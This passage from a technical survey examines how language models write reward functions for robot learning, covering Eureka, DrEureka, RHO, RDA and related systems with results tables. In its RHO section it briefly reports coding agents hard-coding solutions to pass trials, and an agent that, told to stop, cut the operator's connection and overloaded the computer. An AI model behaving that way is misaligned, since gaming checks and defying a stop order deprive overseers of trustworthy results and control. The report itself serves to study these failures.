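rotation = exp(-0.5 * q_dist)
```

In a comment, GPT-4 wrote that the second line keeps `q_dist` between 0 and 1. It doesn't, because `dot` can be negative. The rotation term is 1 both when the object matches the target (`dot` is 1) and when it is half a turn away (`dot` is 0). The hand can still learn from this function, though apparently not in the way GPT-4 intended, because simulators describe an orientation with four numbers, and reversing the sign of all four describes the same orientation. With the signs reversed, a perfect match makes `dot` equal to −1, and the term reaches its maximum of 1.65.

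Readers can at least find such mistakes, because the reward is a short program. Ma and colleagues print the human reward for pushing two blocks next to one of Eureka's. The human code is long and full of disabled lines from earlier attempts, while Eureka's is short and has comments on each term. Readers can also easily see that Eureka's function measures the distance from a single object to both goals, although each of the two blocks has its own goal.

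### Spinning a pen

The best-known demonstration of Eureka is a Shadow Hand that spins a pen between its fingers. Ma and colleagues started from the hand-rotation task and replaced the cube with a pen, without changing the physics. They then used a *curriculum*, training on an easier task first.

In the first stage, Eureka searched for a reward for turning the pen to random target orientations, and a policy trained with the best reward it found. In the second stage, the same policy continued training with the same reward, but the targets followed a fixed sequence that makes up one spin. When the pen reached one target, the simulator set the next, and after the last the sequence started again.

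After both stages, the hand spun the pen for many cycles in a row. A policy trained only on the first stage could not complete a single cycle, and neither could one trained on the spinning sequence from the start. The curriculum was therefore essential. People designed it, and Eureka supplied a reward that worked in both stages.

Ma and colleagues say that manual reward engineering could not previously solve the task. Their experiment doesn't test this claim directly, because they don't report training a policy in the same two stages with a human-written reward.

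### Starting from a person's reward or comments

Eureka can also start from a human-written reward function in place of its first round. Ma and colleagues tried this on several two-handed tasks, including some where the human reward was poor. In every case, the result was better than both the human reward and the reward Eureka wrote from scratch.

GPT-4 revised the human-written reward for the kettle task, in which one hand has to hold a bucket while the other pours water into it. The original reward gave at most 0.5 for bringing the spout to the bucket and subtracted the distances from the fingers to the two handles. According to the log, these distances lowered the reward by about 1.3 per step, while the spout reward stayed close to zero. GPT-4 kept the same quantities but raised the maximum spout reward to 5 and changed the formula so that a typical finger penalty is about 0.3. After this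 single revision, the success rate rose from 11% to 91%.

Ma and colleagues conclude that engineers tend to know which variables matter but are worse at combining them into a reward. The kettle example and Booth and colleagues' experiment with the food-and-water grid both fit this conclusion well.

In another variant, a person's comments replace the log, as in Text2Reward, and GPT-4 writes one candidate per round instead of 16. The person can then ask for qualities that are hard to score, such as a natural way of running. At first the humanoid moved forward in squat jumps. After a comment about this, it waddled like a duck with its torso low, and after the next comment it hopped on one foot. GPT-4 then corrected the hopping but removed its earlier penalty for a low torso, so the person used the fourth comment to ask for the penalty back.

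Twenty students who had not worked on the project then watched two videos in random order, one of this robot and one of the robot trained with Eureka's best automatic reward. Fifteen preferred the robot that had learned from comments, even though it ran about 26% slower. The fitness score measured only speed, so it would have ranked the other robot higher. The evidence for the preference is modest, since all 20 students judged the same pair of videos. With so few viewers, the true share who would prefer the robot that had learned from comments could be anywhere from about 51% to 91%.

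### Is this human-level reward design?

Eureka picks the best of up to 400 candidate rewards, using the same fitness score that decides the final comparison with the human reward. The comparison includes only one human reward. Its designers presumably tried several versions too, as the disabled lines in their code suggest, but they were not necessarily trying to maximise this score.

Eureka's candidate reward functions can vary widely in quality. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports one round of Eureka on a task where a robot arm presses a button. The best of eight candidates led to a success rate of 89%, and the worst to 0%. Choosing the best of many candidates raises the result even if the average candidate is poor.

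The five new training runs at the end remove part of this advantage by showing that the winning reward function also works with other random seeds. But the number of attempts is still unequal. To equalize it, an engineer would also need 400 training runs, or a simple program could use that many to tune the numbers in the human reward. Ma and colleagues report neither comparison. The jump from 11% to 91% on the kettle task suggests that at least some of the human rewards had a lot of room for improvement.

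As in the tests of Text2Reward, the PPO settings favoured the human rewards, because the benchmarks' developers had tuned the settings for those rewards. Ma and colleagues suggest that this is why learning was less smooth with Eureka's rewards, so Eureka might have done even better with neutral settings.

*Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* reports ten runs of NVIDIA's newer version of Eureka on each of five tasks, which give an idea of what a single search achieves. The table shows how the final rewards performed with random seeds that the search had not used. Lower numbers are better for the cart and the quadcopter.

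| Task and measure | Original reward | Eureka, average of ten | Eureka, best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart: squared error of the angle | 0.0048 | 0.0050 | 0.0045 |
| Quadcopter: distance from the goal | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Ant: speed | 7.04 | 5.55 | 7.82 |
| Humanoid: speed | 5.79 | 3.99 | 5.90 |
| Arm and cabinet: share of time with the drawer open | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.26 |

The average search did worse than the original reward on all five tasks. The best of ten searches did better on four, though the differences for the cart and the humanoid are within the margin of error. This is not a replication of the original experiment, because it used GPT-4.1 nano, a small and cheap language model, and eight candidates per round instead of 16. The researchers were also comparing Eureka with their own system. But the result is consistent with the point about selection, since most of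 Eureka's advantage here comes from running it many times and keeping the best result.

The original experiments show that a language model, given many attempts, can find rewards that beat the ones supplied with these benchmarks. That is useful to someone who needs a working policy and has the computers, no matter how many candidates fail. The experiments do not show that GPT-4 designs rewards as well as an expert would in the same number of attempts.

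### What Eureka needs

Eureka needs a fitness score that someone has already written. The benchmarks supply one for each of the 29 tasks. For example, the cabinet counts as open when the drawer has moved more than 0.39, and the ant's score is the distance it covers. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* describes this requirement as Eureka's main limitation, because writing the score can be difficult and the method provides no way to define good performance.

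The fitness score also makes up for poor instructions. The official description of DoorCloseInward, a two-handed task, gives the goal as opening a closed door. However, the fitness score rewards a small distance between the door handles, which seems to mean that the door is shut. A reward that followed the description would therefore fail, but the search can still find one that closes the door because it selects by the score.

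Eureka's dependence on the score becomes a weakness when the score leaves something out. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) describes a humanoid with a Eureka reward that was instructed to push a package to its goal but threw it there. For this reason, the paper's own system judges videos of the robot instead.

Eureka also requires a fast simulator. At the speed of Text2Reward's training runs, 400 consecutive runs would take between eight days and five and a half months. Isaac Gym simulates many copies of the robot at once on a graphics processor (GPU), which Ma and colleagues say speeds up learning by up to a factor of a thousand. In NVIDIA's announcement, project co-leader Linxi Fan described Eureka as a combination of language models and GPU-accelerated simulation.

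Eureka's search takes a lot of computing time. One search of 80 candidates took up to a day on a machine with eight A100 data-centre GPUs. At that rate, five restarts on all 29 tasks could take up to 145 days. Newer hardware has shortened the search. *R²E* (2026), a later system with searches of the same size, took 1.5 to 2 hours for simpler tasks and 6 to 12 hours for robot hands on four RTX 4090 graphics cards.

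The language model adds comparatively little work. *Beyond Scripted Search* (2026) measured about 7,400 tokens (word fragments) per Eureka candidate on ten of the two-handed tasks, counting both input and output. That is about 3 million tokens for 400 candidates.

Because the full search takes so much compute, later papers often compare their methods with a much smaller version of Eureka. *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026) uses a far more capable language model, GPT-6 Astra, but only two rounds of two candidates, to match the training budget of the other methods. Beating this four-candidate version is little evidence of how a method would do against Eureka with 80 or 400 candidates.

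On a physical robot, hundreds of training runs from scratch would be slow and wear out the machine. As with Text2Reward, the robot would also have to measure the positions and speeds that the rewards use. Ma and colleagues mention one preliminary experiment in which a real robot hopped using a policy trained in simulation with a Eureka reward. All their other results come from simulation.

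## DrEureka: from simulation to real robots

Eureka picks rewards by how well the policies trained on them perform in a simulator, which only approximates a real robot. *DrEureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2024) adds the steps needed to transfer a policy to hardware. The "Dr" stands for domain randomisation, which means varying the simulator's physics during training. GPT-4 writes the reward and decides how much the physics should vary. *Text2Reward* reports no success rates for its test on a Franka arm, whereas *DrEureka* reports speeds, distances and times measured on real robots.

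### Why a good simulated policy can fail

The main test robot was the Unitree Go1, a small four-legged machine that had to run forward at 2 m/s. Ma and colleagues first ran plain Eureka, then repeated the search with a safety instruction in the prompt. They trained the policies in this comparison without domain randomisation.

| Prompt | Speed in simulation | Speed on the real robot |
|---|---|---|
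| Task only | 1.83 m/s | 0 |
| Task and safety instruction | 1.70 m/s | 1.21 m/s |

Without the instruction, the simulated robot ran on three feet with its hip dragging on the ground, and the real robot fell on its face at the starting line. Training can produce any motion that earns reward in the simulator, including motions that depend on errors in the simulated physics or that overload the motors without any penalty in simulation.

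Selecting by fitness makes this worse. The fitness score for this task is the sum of exp(−(speed − 2)² / 0.25) over the steps of an episode. If each robot held a constant speed, the dragging robot would score about 0.89 per step and the safer one 0.70, so Eureka's search would select the reward that fails on hardware.

The two reward functions show what the instruction changed. In simplified form, the first is a sum:

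```
reward = exp(-(speed - 2)**2 / 2)
reward -= 0.25 * change_in_action
reward -= 0.25 * turning_speed
```

The second is a product:

```
reward = exp(-abs(speed - 2))
reward *= exp(-5 * abs(torso_height - 0.34))
reward *= exp(-5 * tilt)
reward *= 0 if joint_past_limit else 1
reward *= exp(-0.1 * change_in_action)
```

The first function has no term for height, so it does not directly penalize a dragging hip. In the second, a torso 10 cm too low reduces the reward by 39% at any speed, and a joint past its limit reduces it to zero.

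Ma and colleagues describe the pipeline as free of human intervention, but a person decided what counted as safe and wrote the safety instruction. The instruction specifies a torso height of 0.34, an upright torso, smooth leg movements and joints within their limits. GPT-4 turned each of these requirements into a term in the reward and supplied the formula and the weights.

### Varying the physics

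A simulator needs values for friction, mass, motor strength and other quantities, and nobody knows them exactly for a particular robot on a particular floor. With *domain randomisation*, the simulator draws these values at random from set ranges, so the policy has to work under many versions of the physics. Ranges that are too narrow may exclude the real values, while ranges that are too wide may make the policy learn an overly forceful way of moving or fail to learn at all. Engineers usually choose the ranges by hand.

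In the notation F(A(R)) from the reward design problem, there are now two things to choose, the reward R and the ranges, and F is the score on the real robot. That score is unavailable during training. DrEureka therefore works in three steps:

1. Eureka searches for a reward, with the safety instruction in its prompt. This produces a reward and a first policy, trained with the default physics.
2. A program tests that policy under altered physics. It changes one quantity at a time, leaves the others at their defaults, and records the lowest and highest values at which the policy still succeeds. This step needs no further training.
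3. GPT-4 receives the surviving ranges, picks which quantities to randomise, and sets a range for each. It does this 16 times independently, and a new policy trains with each set of ranges.

The table gives part of one example for the Go1:

| Quantity | Values tested | Values survived | GPT-4's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friction | 0 to 10 | 0 to 10 | 0.5 to 5 |
| Added mass | −10 to 10 | −5 to 5 | −2 to 2 |
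| Shift in centre of mass | −10 to 10 | −0.1 to 0.1 | −0.05 to 0.05 |
| Motor strength (1 is normal) | 0 to 2 | 0.5 to 2 | 0.75 to 1.75 |
| Change in gravity | −10 to 10 | −1 to 1 | −0.2 to 0.2 |

GPT-4 gave a reason for each choice, describing the changes in gravity, for instance, as "small tweaks to represent minor slopes". But it randomised all 13 quantities in this example, and for seven of them it chose a range exactly half as wide as the surviving range. Halving every range might have worked nearly as well, but the paper does not test this.

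### The quadruped on a real track

Ma and colleagues ran the policies on a five-metre track in the lab. The human-designed baseline was a published reward with its own randomisation ranges.

| Reward | Randomisation | Speed (m/s) | Distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 1.32 | 4.17 |
| DrEureka | None | 1.21 | 4.17 |
| DrEureka | Human | 1.35 | 4.83 |
| DrEureka | Full surviving ranges | 1.43 | 4.33 |
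| DrEureka | Random choice within surviving ranges | 0.98 | 2.81 |
| DrEureka | GPT-4 without the surviving ranges | 0.09 | 0.31 |
| DrEureka | GPT-4 with them, average of 16 | 1.66 | 4.64 |
| DrEureka | GPT-4 with them, best of 16 | 1.83 | 5.00 |

With the same human-designed randomisation, the human reward and DrEureka's reward produced almost the same speed. Most of DrEureka's advantage on hardware therefore seems to come from its randomisation. The baseline's task was also harder, because its policy learned to run at a range of speeds, while DrEureka's learned to run only at 2 m/s.

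The average of the 16 policies is a fairer comparison with the human baseline than the best policy, because the researchers found the best one by running all 16 on the real robot. Their simulated scores are not comparable, since each policy trains under different physics. Several of the smaller gaps in the table are also uncertain, because the speeds for the human baseline and for the full surviving ranges both had standard deviations of about 0.45.

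The result without the surviving ranges is much clearer. Fifteen of those 16 policies moved so jerkily that the researchers counted their speed as zero, and many immediately triggered the motors' protective cut-off. The remaining policy must have averaged about 1.4 m/s. Ma and colleagues also take this as evidence that GPT-4 had not memorised the published ranges, because if it had, it could have reproduced them without help.

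Two established search methods, the cross-entropy method and Bayesian optimisation, adjusted the ranges using results from the real robot. Even when they started from the surviving ranges, the cross-entropy method reached only 1.46 m/s after 10 hours and Bayesian optimisation only 1.28 m/s after 20 hours, while DrEureka took three hours. The best DrEureka policy also matched or beat the human-designed one on artificial grass, on a pavement and with socks on the robot's feet.

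### Turning a cube and balancing on a ball

The second hardware test used a LEAP hand, a low-cost robot hand with three fingers and a thumb. The hand had 20 seconds to turn a cube as far as possible. The policy received the hand's joint angles but no sensor data about the cube.

| Policy | Rotation | Time before dropping the cube |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 3.24 rad (half a turn) | 20.0 s |
| DrEureka, average | 4.67 rad | 16.3 s |
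| DrEureka, best | 9.39 rad (one and a half turns) | 20.0 s |

The paper's introduction says the best policy made nearly 300% more rotations than the human one, but its score of 9.39 is 2.9 times the human policy's 3.24, or 190% more. On average, DrEureka's policies turned the cube further than the human one but dropped it sooner.

The difference between the reward functions explains some of the gap. The simulator sometimes produces false, extreme rotation speeds, so the human-written reward stops increasing above 0.25 rad/s. At that speed, a hand would turn the cube 5 radians in 20 seconds. GPT-4's reward keeps increasing above 0.25 rad/s but levels off at 1.25 per step, which limits the effect of false readings while still rewarding faster rotation.

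For the last test, the Go1 had to balance and walk on a yoga ball. Isaac Gym could not simulate a soft ball accurately, so the policy trained on a rigid one, and the prompt for GPT-4 mentioned the difference. The robot stayed on the ball for an average of 10.7 seconds in simulation, where the physics varied widely, and 15.4 seconds in the lab. In the lab, a person held it on a horizontal leash to keep it in a safe area. Outdoors, with a limit on its speed, it stayed on the ball for over four minutes, including on grass and after kicks to the ball.

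The generated reward for this task gives the robot a nearly constant amount for every step it doesn't fall, minus penalties for jerky or large actions. Its balance term falls only from 0.98 to 0.90 as the feet move from 10 cm to 50 cm from the top of the ball. There was no human-designed reward for this task, so the experiment shows that the method can solve something new, but not that it does better than an engineer would. The simulation included a motor model that earlier researchers had fitted to data from real robots.

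### The gap in later systems

Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *HARBOR*, automated more of the process. Their agents set up the simulator, build the task, write the reward and tune the randomisation. The user supplies recordings of real motion, which the agents use to fit the simulator's physics, and gives feedback on the ranges. The researchers then ran each policy ten times on real hardware. These are the results for policies trained in IsaacLab, a successor to Isaac Gym:

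| Task | Success in simulation | Success on the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Stack cubes | 89% | 50% |
| Put an object in a drawer | 94% | 60% |
| Lift a box with two arms | 100% | 80% |
| Grasp with a dexterous hand | 97% | 90% |

The choice of simulator also mattered. Policies from another simulator, MJLab, also lifted the box every time in simulation, but in only two of ten real attempts. A high score in simulation is therefore weak evidence that a policy will work on a real robot, even if the system was designed to transfer policies to hardware.

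### ARCHIE: one attempt at the reward

DrEureka still trains dozens of policies to find its reward. Turcato, Iovino and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Autonomous Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Robotic Manipulation with Large Language Models*, tried to get a usable reward from GPT-4 in one attempt. Their system, ARCHIE, has GPT-4 write the dense reward terms and two tests, one for success and one for failure, based on a person's description of each. A fixed formula then sets the reward for success:

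10 × T × max(B, 1)

T is the maximum number of steps in an episode, and B is the sum of the positive reward terms at that moment. The arm that scored best by never lifting its cube collected a total reward of about 125. With ARCHIE's limit of 1,000 steps, success earns at least 10,000. Turcato and colleagues prove that success always outweighs the rewards collected before it, provided that each positive term is at its highest when the task succeeds. The formula can't correct a faulty success test, so it would give the same large reward for the wrong result.

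In simulation, ARCHIE's rewards led to high success rates on most of ten tasks for ABB's two-armed YuMi robot, including pushing, picking and insertion. Hand-written rewards based only on distance solved just a few, but they are a weak baseline, and the comparison did not include Eureka. The hardware evidence consists of videos in which the real arms follow trajectories that the policy produced in simulation. The paper reports no success rates on hardware.

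Turcato and colleagues also had GPT-4 write control programs for the same ten tasks, with no training, but the programs solved none of them.

### Coding agents that write the controller

A year later, more capable models could do this for some tasks. In *Act-Observe-Rewrite*, Kumar (2026) had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, write a complete Python controller for a simulated arm. After each attempt, the agent uses camera images and a log to work out what went wrong, then rewrites the code. It doesn't train a neural network or write a reward function.

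On robosuite's Lift task, the first controller never got down to the cube because its depth estimate was off by 2.5 cm. The second reached the cube but pressed down while closing the gripper. The third lifted it, then succeeded in all four further trials. A task with a drinks can took two calls to the model, followed by 20 successes in 20 trials. Stacking two cubes took 20 versions and reached 91%. One fault was a wrong sign in a camera formula, which put the cubes 5 to 8 cm from where they were, and changing a reward would not have fixed it. The method depends heavily on the agent, since OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.3 failed all three tasks within the same number of attempts. All of Kumar's results come from simulation.

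*RHO* (Elmaaroufi, Svegliato and colleagues, 2026) turned this into a longer search. Coding agents edit a whole repository of control code, run it in simulation, and keep the versions that do best on at least one test case. The final program runs without a language model. On seven robosuite tasks, it succeeded in 70.0% of 700 trials, ranging from 100% for wiping up a spill to 1% for fitting a nut onto a peg. The previous best agent, from *CaP-X* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), reached 68.3% but made up to 66 language model calls per trial. Programs written by seven of the CaP-X researchers averaged 88.5% on that benchmark.

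The RHO search cost $2,821 in model use. It also needed protection against a different kind of reward hacking, in which the agent writing the code cheats. In early runs, agents hard-coded solutions to individual trials. When one agent was told to stop, it instead cut off the operator's connection and overloaded the computer.

RHO's results also come only from simulation, but other code-writing agents have worked on hardware. *When the World Is the Test Suite*, a survey by Li, Luo and colleagues (2026), describes AMP1, which controls a real robot arm through Python code and has no ready-made grasping skills. With Claude Opus 5.5, it succeeded in 104 of 108 trials across twelve tasks, or 94 without automatic recovery from robot errors. The neural policy π0.5 succeeded in 30.

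### What each method needs

| Method | What people supply | Policies to train | Real trials | Hardware results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrEureka | Fitness score, safety instruction | 80 in a reward search, then 48 | To choose among 16 sets of ranges | Measured on two robots |
| ARCHIE | Descriptions of success and failure | One reward, no repeated search | None | Video only |
| Act-Observe-Rewrite | Task description, basic arm control | None | None | None |
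| RHO | Scoring program, vision and motion tools | None | None | None |

All four use a simulator, but some use it much more than others. Act-Observe-Rewrite needed so few attempts that it could plausibly learn on a real arm, though Kumar leaves that to future work. RHO's agents ran candidate programs 576 times while editing, not counting the runs used to score them.

RHO also depends on a reward. It accepts a new version of a program only if that version earns at least as much of the benchmark's shaped reward as the previous one, and in most runs it has to earn more. The benchmark's developers had already written this reward, so the agents didn't have to, but someone would have to write one for a new task. The simulated tests of RHO and Act-Observe-Rewrite mainly involved picking up, moving and placing objects. Neither method has been tried on running, balancing on a ball or turning a cube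 in the hand, where DrEureka's trained policies have to react continuously to a moving body or object.

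## RDA and other systems that judge behaviour without a built-in score

Eureka needs a coded fitness score, and the code may leave out much of what the designer wanted. HumanoidBench, a set of simulated tasks for a humanoid robot, includes one in which the robot pushes a package to a target. The success test printed by Lee and colleagues comes down to two lines:

```
distance = norm(package_xy - target_xy)
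success  = distance < 0.1
```

The test ignores the package's height and everything the robot did beforehand, so a package passes even if it is flying over the target. This is how a humanoid trained with a Eureka reward could succeed by throwing the package.

*REvolve* (Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues, 2024) calls the need for a fitness score a chicken-and-egg dilemma, because anyone who could design a good score could arguably design a good reward just as easily. The argument fails for lifting a cube, where the success test takes one line of code but a dense reward requires many design choices. It is much more convincing for driving a car well, which people can recognise but struggle to express as a number.

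### Testing a reward before training on it

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback*, still use a yes-or-no success label, but they use it to avoid training runs. In their system, CARD, GPT-4 writes one reward function, a policy trains on it, and GPT-4 then revises the function twice. Before training on a revision, CARD runs a check called *Trajectory Preference Evaluation*. It takes recorded attempts from earlier training, some successful and some not, and calculates what the new reward would have paid for each:

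(r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …) / number of steps

A reward passes the strict definition if the lowest-scoring success beats the highest-scoring failure. In practice, CARD accepts a reward that scores the success above the failure in more than 80% of pairs. If three successes score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two failures score 0.5 and 0.2, five of the six pairs (83%) are in the right order, so CARD accepts the reward even though it fails the strict definition.

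CARD trains a policy on the reward only if the reward passes. Otherwise, CARD tells GPT-4 how often the ranking was right and gives it details of two of the attempts.

Sun and colleagues divide the total reward by the number of steps because many simulators end an episode at success, so failed episodes have more time to collect reward. But a policy learns to maximise the total, and the division hides one of the most important mistakes. For example, the cube reward whose best policy is never to lift would pass the check, because lifting at once averages 2.25 per step and gripping forever averages at most 1.25. CARD would detect the problem only by training a policy on that reward. The check also covers only behaviour that earlier policies produced, which must include at least one success.

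CARD writes three rewards per task and always trains on the first, so the check can save at most two training runs. CARD used about 14,000 tokens per task and Eureka about 663,000. Most of that saving comes from writing one candidate at a time instead of 16. Sun and colleagues report that CARD did about as well as the expert rewards or better on ten of 12 manipulation tasks from Meta-World and ManiSkill2. On two tasks, performance fell considerably after a third round of revision.

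### Human preferences in place of a score

REvolve has people compare policies. In its driving task, evaluators watch two clips of 30 to 40 seconds, choose the better one or call a tie, and tick boxes for aspects of the driving that they liked or would improve. The Elo system, which is also used to rate chess players, turns these choices into fitness scores. A policy gains points when evaluators prefer it, and gains more if the other policy is highly rated.

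REvolve's search also differs from Eureka's. It keeps several groups of reward functions, and GPT-4 creates new ones by either changing one component of an existing function or combining the best components of two. Functions with higher ratings are more likely to be chosen for this, and a new function joins its group if its rating is at least the group's average. Functions occasionally move between groups. If a reward function has a good term for smooth steering and a bad one for speed, Eureka will probably discard the whole function, whereas REvolve can reuse the steering term in a new one.

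Hazra and colleagues report better policies than Eureka's in driving, humanoid running and opening a door with a simulated hand, with the same number of candidates per round. But people have to watch and compare the policies, and comparing every pair among 16 would take 120 comparisons, or at least two hours, per round. Elo ratings can work with fewer pairs, but the viewing time still grows with the number of candidates.

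### Choosing a racing driver

*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) relies mainly on a *vision-language model*, which accepts images or video as well as text, to watch the agents' behaviour. (Michel Ma, the first author, is not the Ma who led Eureka.) The goal was to train a driver for the racing game Gran Turismo 7 that could compete with GT Sophy, Sony's champion-level agent. Training GT Sophy takes about ten days on one A100 processor and a dozen PlayStation 4 consoles. Each candidate trained for a fifth as long, or about two days at that rate.

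The system therefore writes more rewards than it can afford to train on, and filters them using preferences from earlier rounds. For each pair of recorded drives, it checks whether the new reward gives a higher average to the drive that the vision-language model preferred. If the reward agrees on P of N pairs, its *trajectory alignment coefficient* is

(2P − N) / N

Agreement on 36 of 45 pairs gives a score of 0.6, full agreement gives 1, and a random reward would score about 0. Only the highest-scoring rewards go on to training. The filter resembles CARD's but needs no success label. It cannot be used in the first round because no preferences have been stored.

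After training, GPT-4.1 receives video and driving data for every pair of policies and picks the better driver. A Bradley–Terry model then gives each policy a strength b, chosen so that the formula

chance that policy i beats policy j = exp(bᵢ) / (exp(bᵢ) + exp(bⱼ))

fits GPT-4.1's choices as well as possible. A person watches only the strongest policy and writes comments for the next round.

Michel Ma and colleagues report drivers competitive with GT Sophy, whose reward reinforcement learning experts and game designers had spent a long time refining. The comparison is demanding, but it covers one car on one track, and one of the researchers gave all the human feedback. The team also worked on naming and commenting the variables available to the language model. The method assumes that a vision-language model can tell good driving from bad as well as a person can, but *A Bird's-Eye View of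 Iterative Reward Design* has since documented errors by visual judges.

### RDA: a score and a critique for each step

A preference identifies the better policy, but it doesn't say what to change in the reward. The Reward Design Agent, or RDA, released by Lee and colleagues in June 2026, adds a written diagnosis. GPT-5 does all the writing and judging in a loop of five rounds:

1. It splits the instruction into subtasks, about five for a simple task and up to ten for a long one.
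2. It writes several reward functions with terms for the subtasks, four per round on ManiSkill and eight on HumanoidBench.
3. A policy trains on each function, and the program records three attempts by each policy.
4. For every attempt, GPT-5 receives images and the value of each reward term over time. It describes the behaviour in each subtask, scores it 0, 0.5 or 1, and gives a reason.
5. The reward whose policy has the highest average score wins. GPT-5 rewrites at most one subtask to make it clearer, then revises the winning reward.

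In an example from the package task, the humanoid leaned on the box with its upper body instead of pushing with both hands:

| Subtask | Score |
|---|---|
| Stand upright | 0.5 |
| Walk to the box and get behind it | 1 |
| Place both hands on its rear face | 0.5 |
| Line up with the destination | 1 |
| Push while keeping balance | 0.5 |
| Adjust the force to move the box smoothly | 0.5 |
| Stop within 0.1 m of the target | 0.5 |

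The average is 0.64, even though the box never came close enough to pass the success test. GPT-5 wrote that the robot had pushed with its torso and forearms because the reward for moving the box outweighed the one for hand contact. It then changed the third subtask to require continuous contact with both palms, and added this to the reward:

```
both_hands = min(left_contact, right_contact)
push       = push * both_hands
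progress   = progress * both_hands
```

If one hand has a contact score of 0.9 and the other 0.1, the robot now gets only a tenth of the reward for pushing. Averaging the two scores would have given it half.

The diagnosis can also explain an outright failure. In PlugCharger, a robot arm has to insert a charger into a socket to within 5 mm. One policy carried the charger to the opening, lined it up and hovered there. GPT-5's diagnosis was that the reward barely increased over the last stretch. A revised reward includes the term exp(−distance / 0.01), which applies only while the arm holds the charger and keeps it aligned. The term rises from 0.14 at 2 cm to 0.37 at 1 cm and 0.61 at 5 mm, so the policy earns more reward as it pushes the charger in.

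### RDA against Eureka and human rewards

Lee and colleagues compared RDA with Eureka on 12 tabletop tasks from ManiSkill and four whole-body tasks from HumanoidBench, giving both methods the same language model, instructions and computing budget. They measured *success* with each benchmark's own test. For *alignment*, GPT-4.1 rated from video how well the behaviour followed the instruction.

| Reward | ManiSkill success | ManiSkill alignment | HumanoidBench success | HumanoidBench alignment |
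|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDA | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | Slightly above 0.42 | 0.47 |
| Human, dense | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.25 |

On ManiSkill, RDA's small lead in success may come from a single task, PlugCharger, which only RDA solved. If Eureka scored close to zero there, that task alone would put RDA's average about 0.08 ahead. The actual gap is 0.03, so Eureka would have done slightly better on average across the other 11 tasks.

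The alignment gap on HumanoidBench is much larger. In the package task, RDA reached full success early in the search, when its alignment was only 0.30. By the end, its alignment had risen to 0.68, compared with 0.28 for Eureka and 0.08 for the human reward. The paper describes these scores as ratings from 1 to 5 divided by 5, but the lowest possible score would then be 0.2, which is above the human reward's 0.08. If a rating of 1 instead maps to 0 and a rating of 5 maps to 1, Eureka's average rating on HumanoidBench is about 2.9, close to "partially correct" in the rating instructions, and RDA's is 3.8, close to "mostly correct".

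No people rated the videos. The comparison also favoured RDA, because it selects rewards using one OpenAI model's judgement of how well the behaviour follows the instruction, and another OpenAI model then grades the result on much the same question. HumanoidBench has no written task descriptions, so Lee and colleagues wrote them. This put the human rewards at a disadvantage, because the benchmark's developers had not designed them to satisfy details such as pushing with both hands.

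A further experiment added RDA's parts to Eureka one at a time, using the charger and package tasks:

| Version | Alignment | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| Plus starting from the previous best policy | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Plus analysis of recorded attempts | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Plus subtasks (full RDA) | 0.84 | 1.00 |

The analysis clearly matters most, but it combines images with detailed reward values, so the experiment does not show how much of the gain comes from the images. The analysis also does not replace a broad search. With one candidate per round instead of eight, RDA's success fell from 1.00 to 0.20 and its alignment from 0.84 to 0.46. A full search took 20 to 40 GPU-hours for a ManiSkill task and 240 to 360 for a HumanoidBench task.

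RDA also still uses a coded test of success. GPT-5 reads the success condition when it writes the subtasks and the reward, adds a large bonus for meeting it, and receives the success rate before each revision. RDA selects rewards by their visual score, but the experiments don't show how well it would work on a task without a coded success condition. Lee and colleagues also report that the rewards for different subtasks can conflict. In a basketball task, the reward for catching the ball discouraged the robot from throwing it.

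### ROOT: behaviours that users describe

Some instructions mainly specify how a robot should move. In a trot, a four-legged robot moves diagonally opposite legs together, but a robot rewarded for going forward may pull itself along with its front legs and drag the hind ones. *ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) starts from a description of a movement such as a trot and searches for rewards that produce it.

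ROOT saves every experiment in a tree. Each entry holds the reward code, the policy, the change being tested, and a video model's written description of what the robot did. Three language-model roles plan the next experiment. One proposes a change, another checks it against past attempts, and the third decides which earlier reward to build on. ROOT can therefore return to a partly successful reward after a later change makes things worse, which Eureka can't do. At the end, it compares the descriptions and picks the policy that seems closest to the request.

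Sadikoglu and colleagues measured footwork from the simulator's data, using formulas that differ between tasks. Their comparison also included Text2Reward, Language to Rewards, CARD and LAPP, which learns a reward from a language model's preferences between recorded movements.

| Robot and gait | Eureka | ROOT | Best of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree Go2, trot | 79.6% | 86.8% | 79.5% |
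| Unitree Go2, pace (legs on one side together) | 74.9% | 78.4% | 77.5% |
| Unitree Go2, canter | 0.8% | 70.5% | 70.8% |
| Ant, sideways like a crab | 1.8% | 47.7% | 65.2% |
| Ant, creeping like a spider | 1.0% | 35.5% | 54.4% |

ROOT is more consistent than any single rival, but another method beats it on three of the five gaits. Each result comes from one selected policy, so it is unclear how much a second search's results would differ. When people compared the methods on the last three gaits, they preferred ROOT in 51 to 63% of cases, a modest lead.

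The ratings from a panel of three vision-language models are harder to trust. The panel rated Language to Rewards' trot 4.61 out of 5 and ROOT's 4.67, although their footwork scores were 9.8% and about 87%. The footwork score also includes speed, smoothness and staying upright, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that the legs moved in the wrong order. But the panel's ratings are a poor guide to whether a robot is trotting well if they barely differ when the footwork scores are so far apart.

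On the last three gaits, removing the record of past experiments cut average footwork from 51% to 11%, and removing the video feedback as well cut it to 2%. Sadikoglu and colleagues did not test the record without the video feedback. They moved the trotting policy to a real Go2, where it kept the diagonal pattern and had a steadier rhythm than the manufacturer's controller.

### Rewards straight from video

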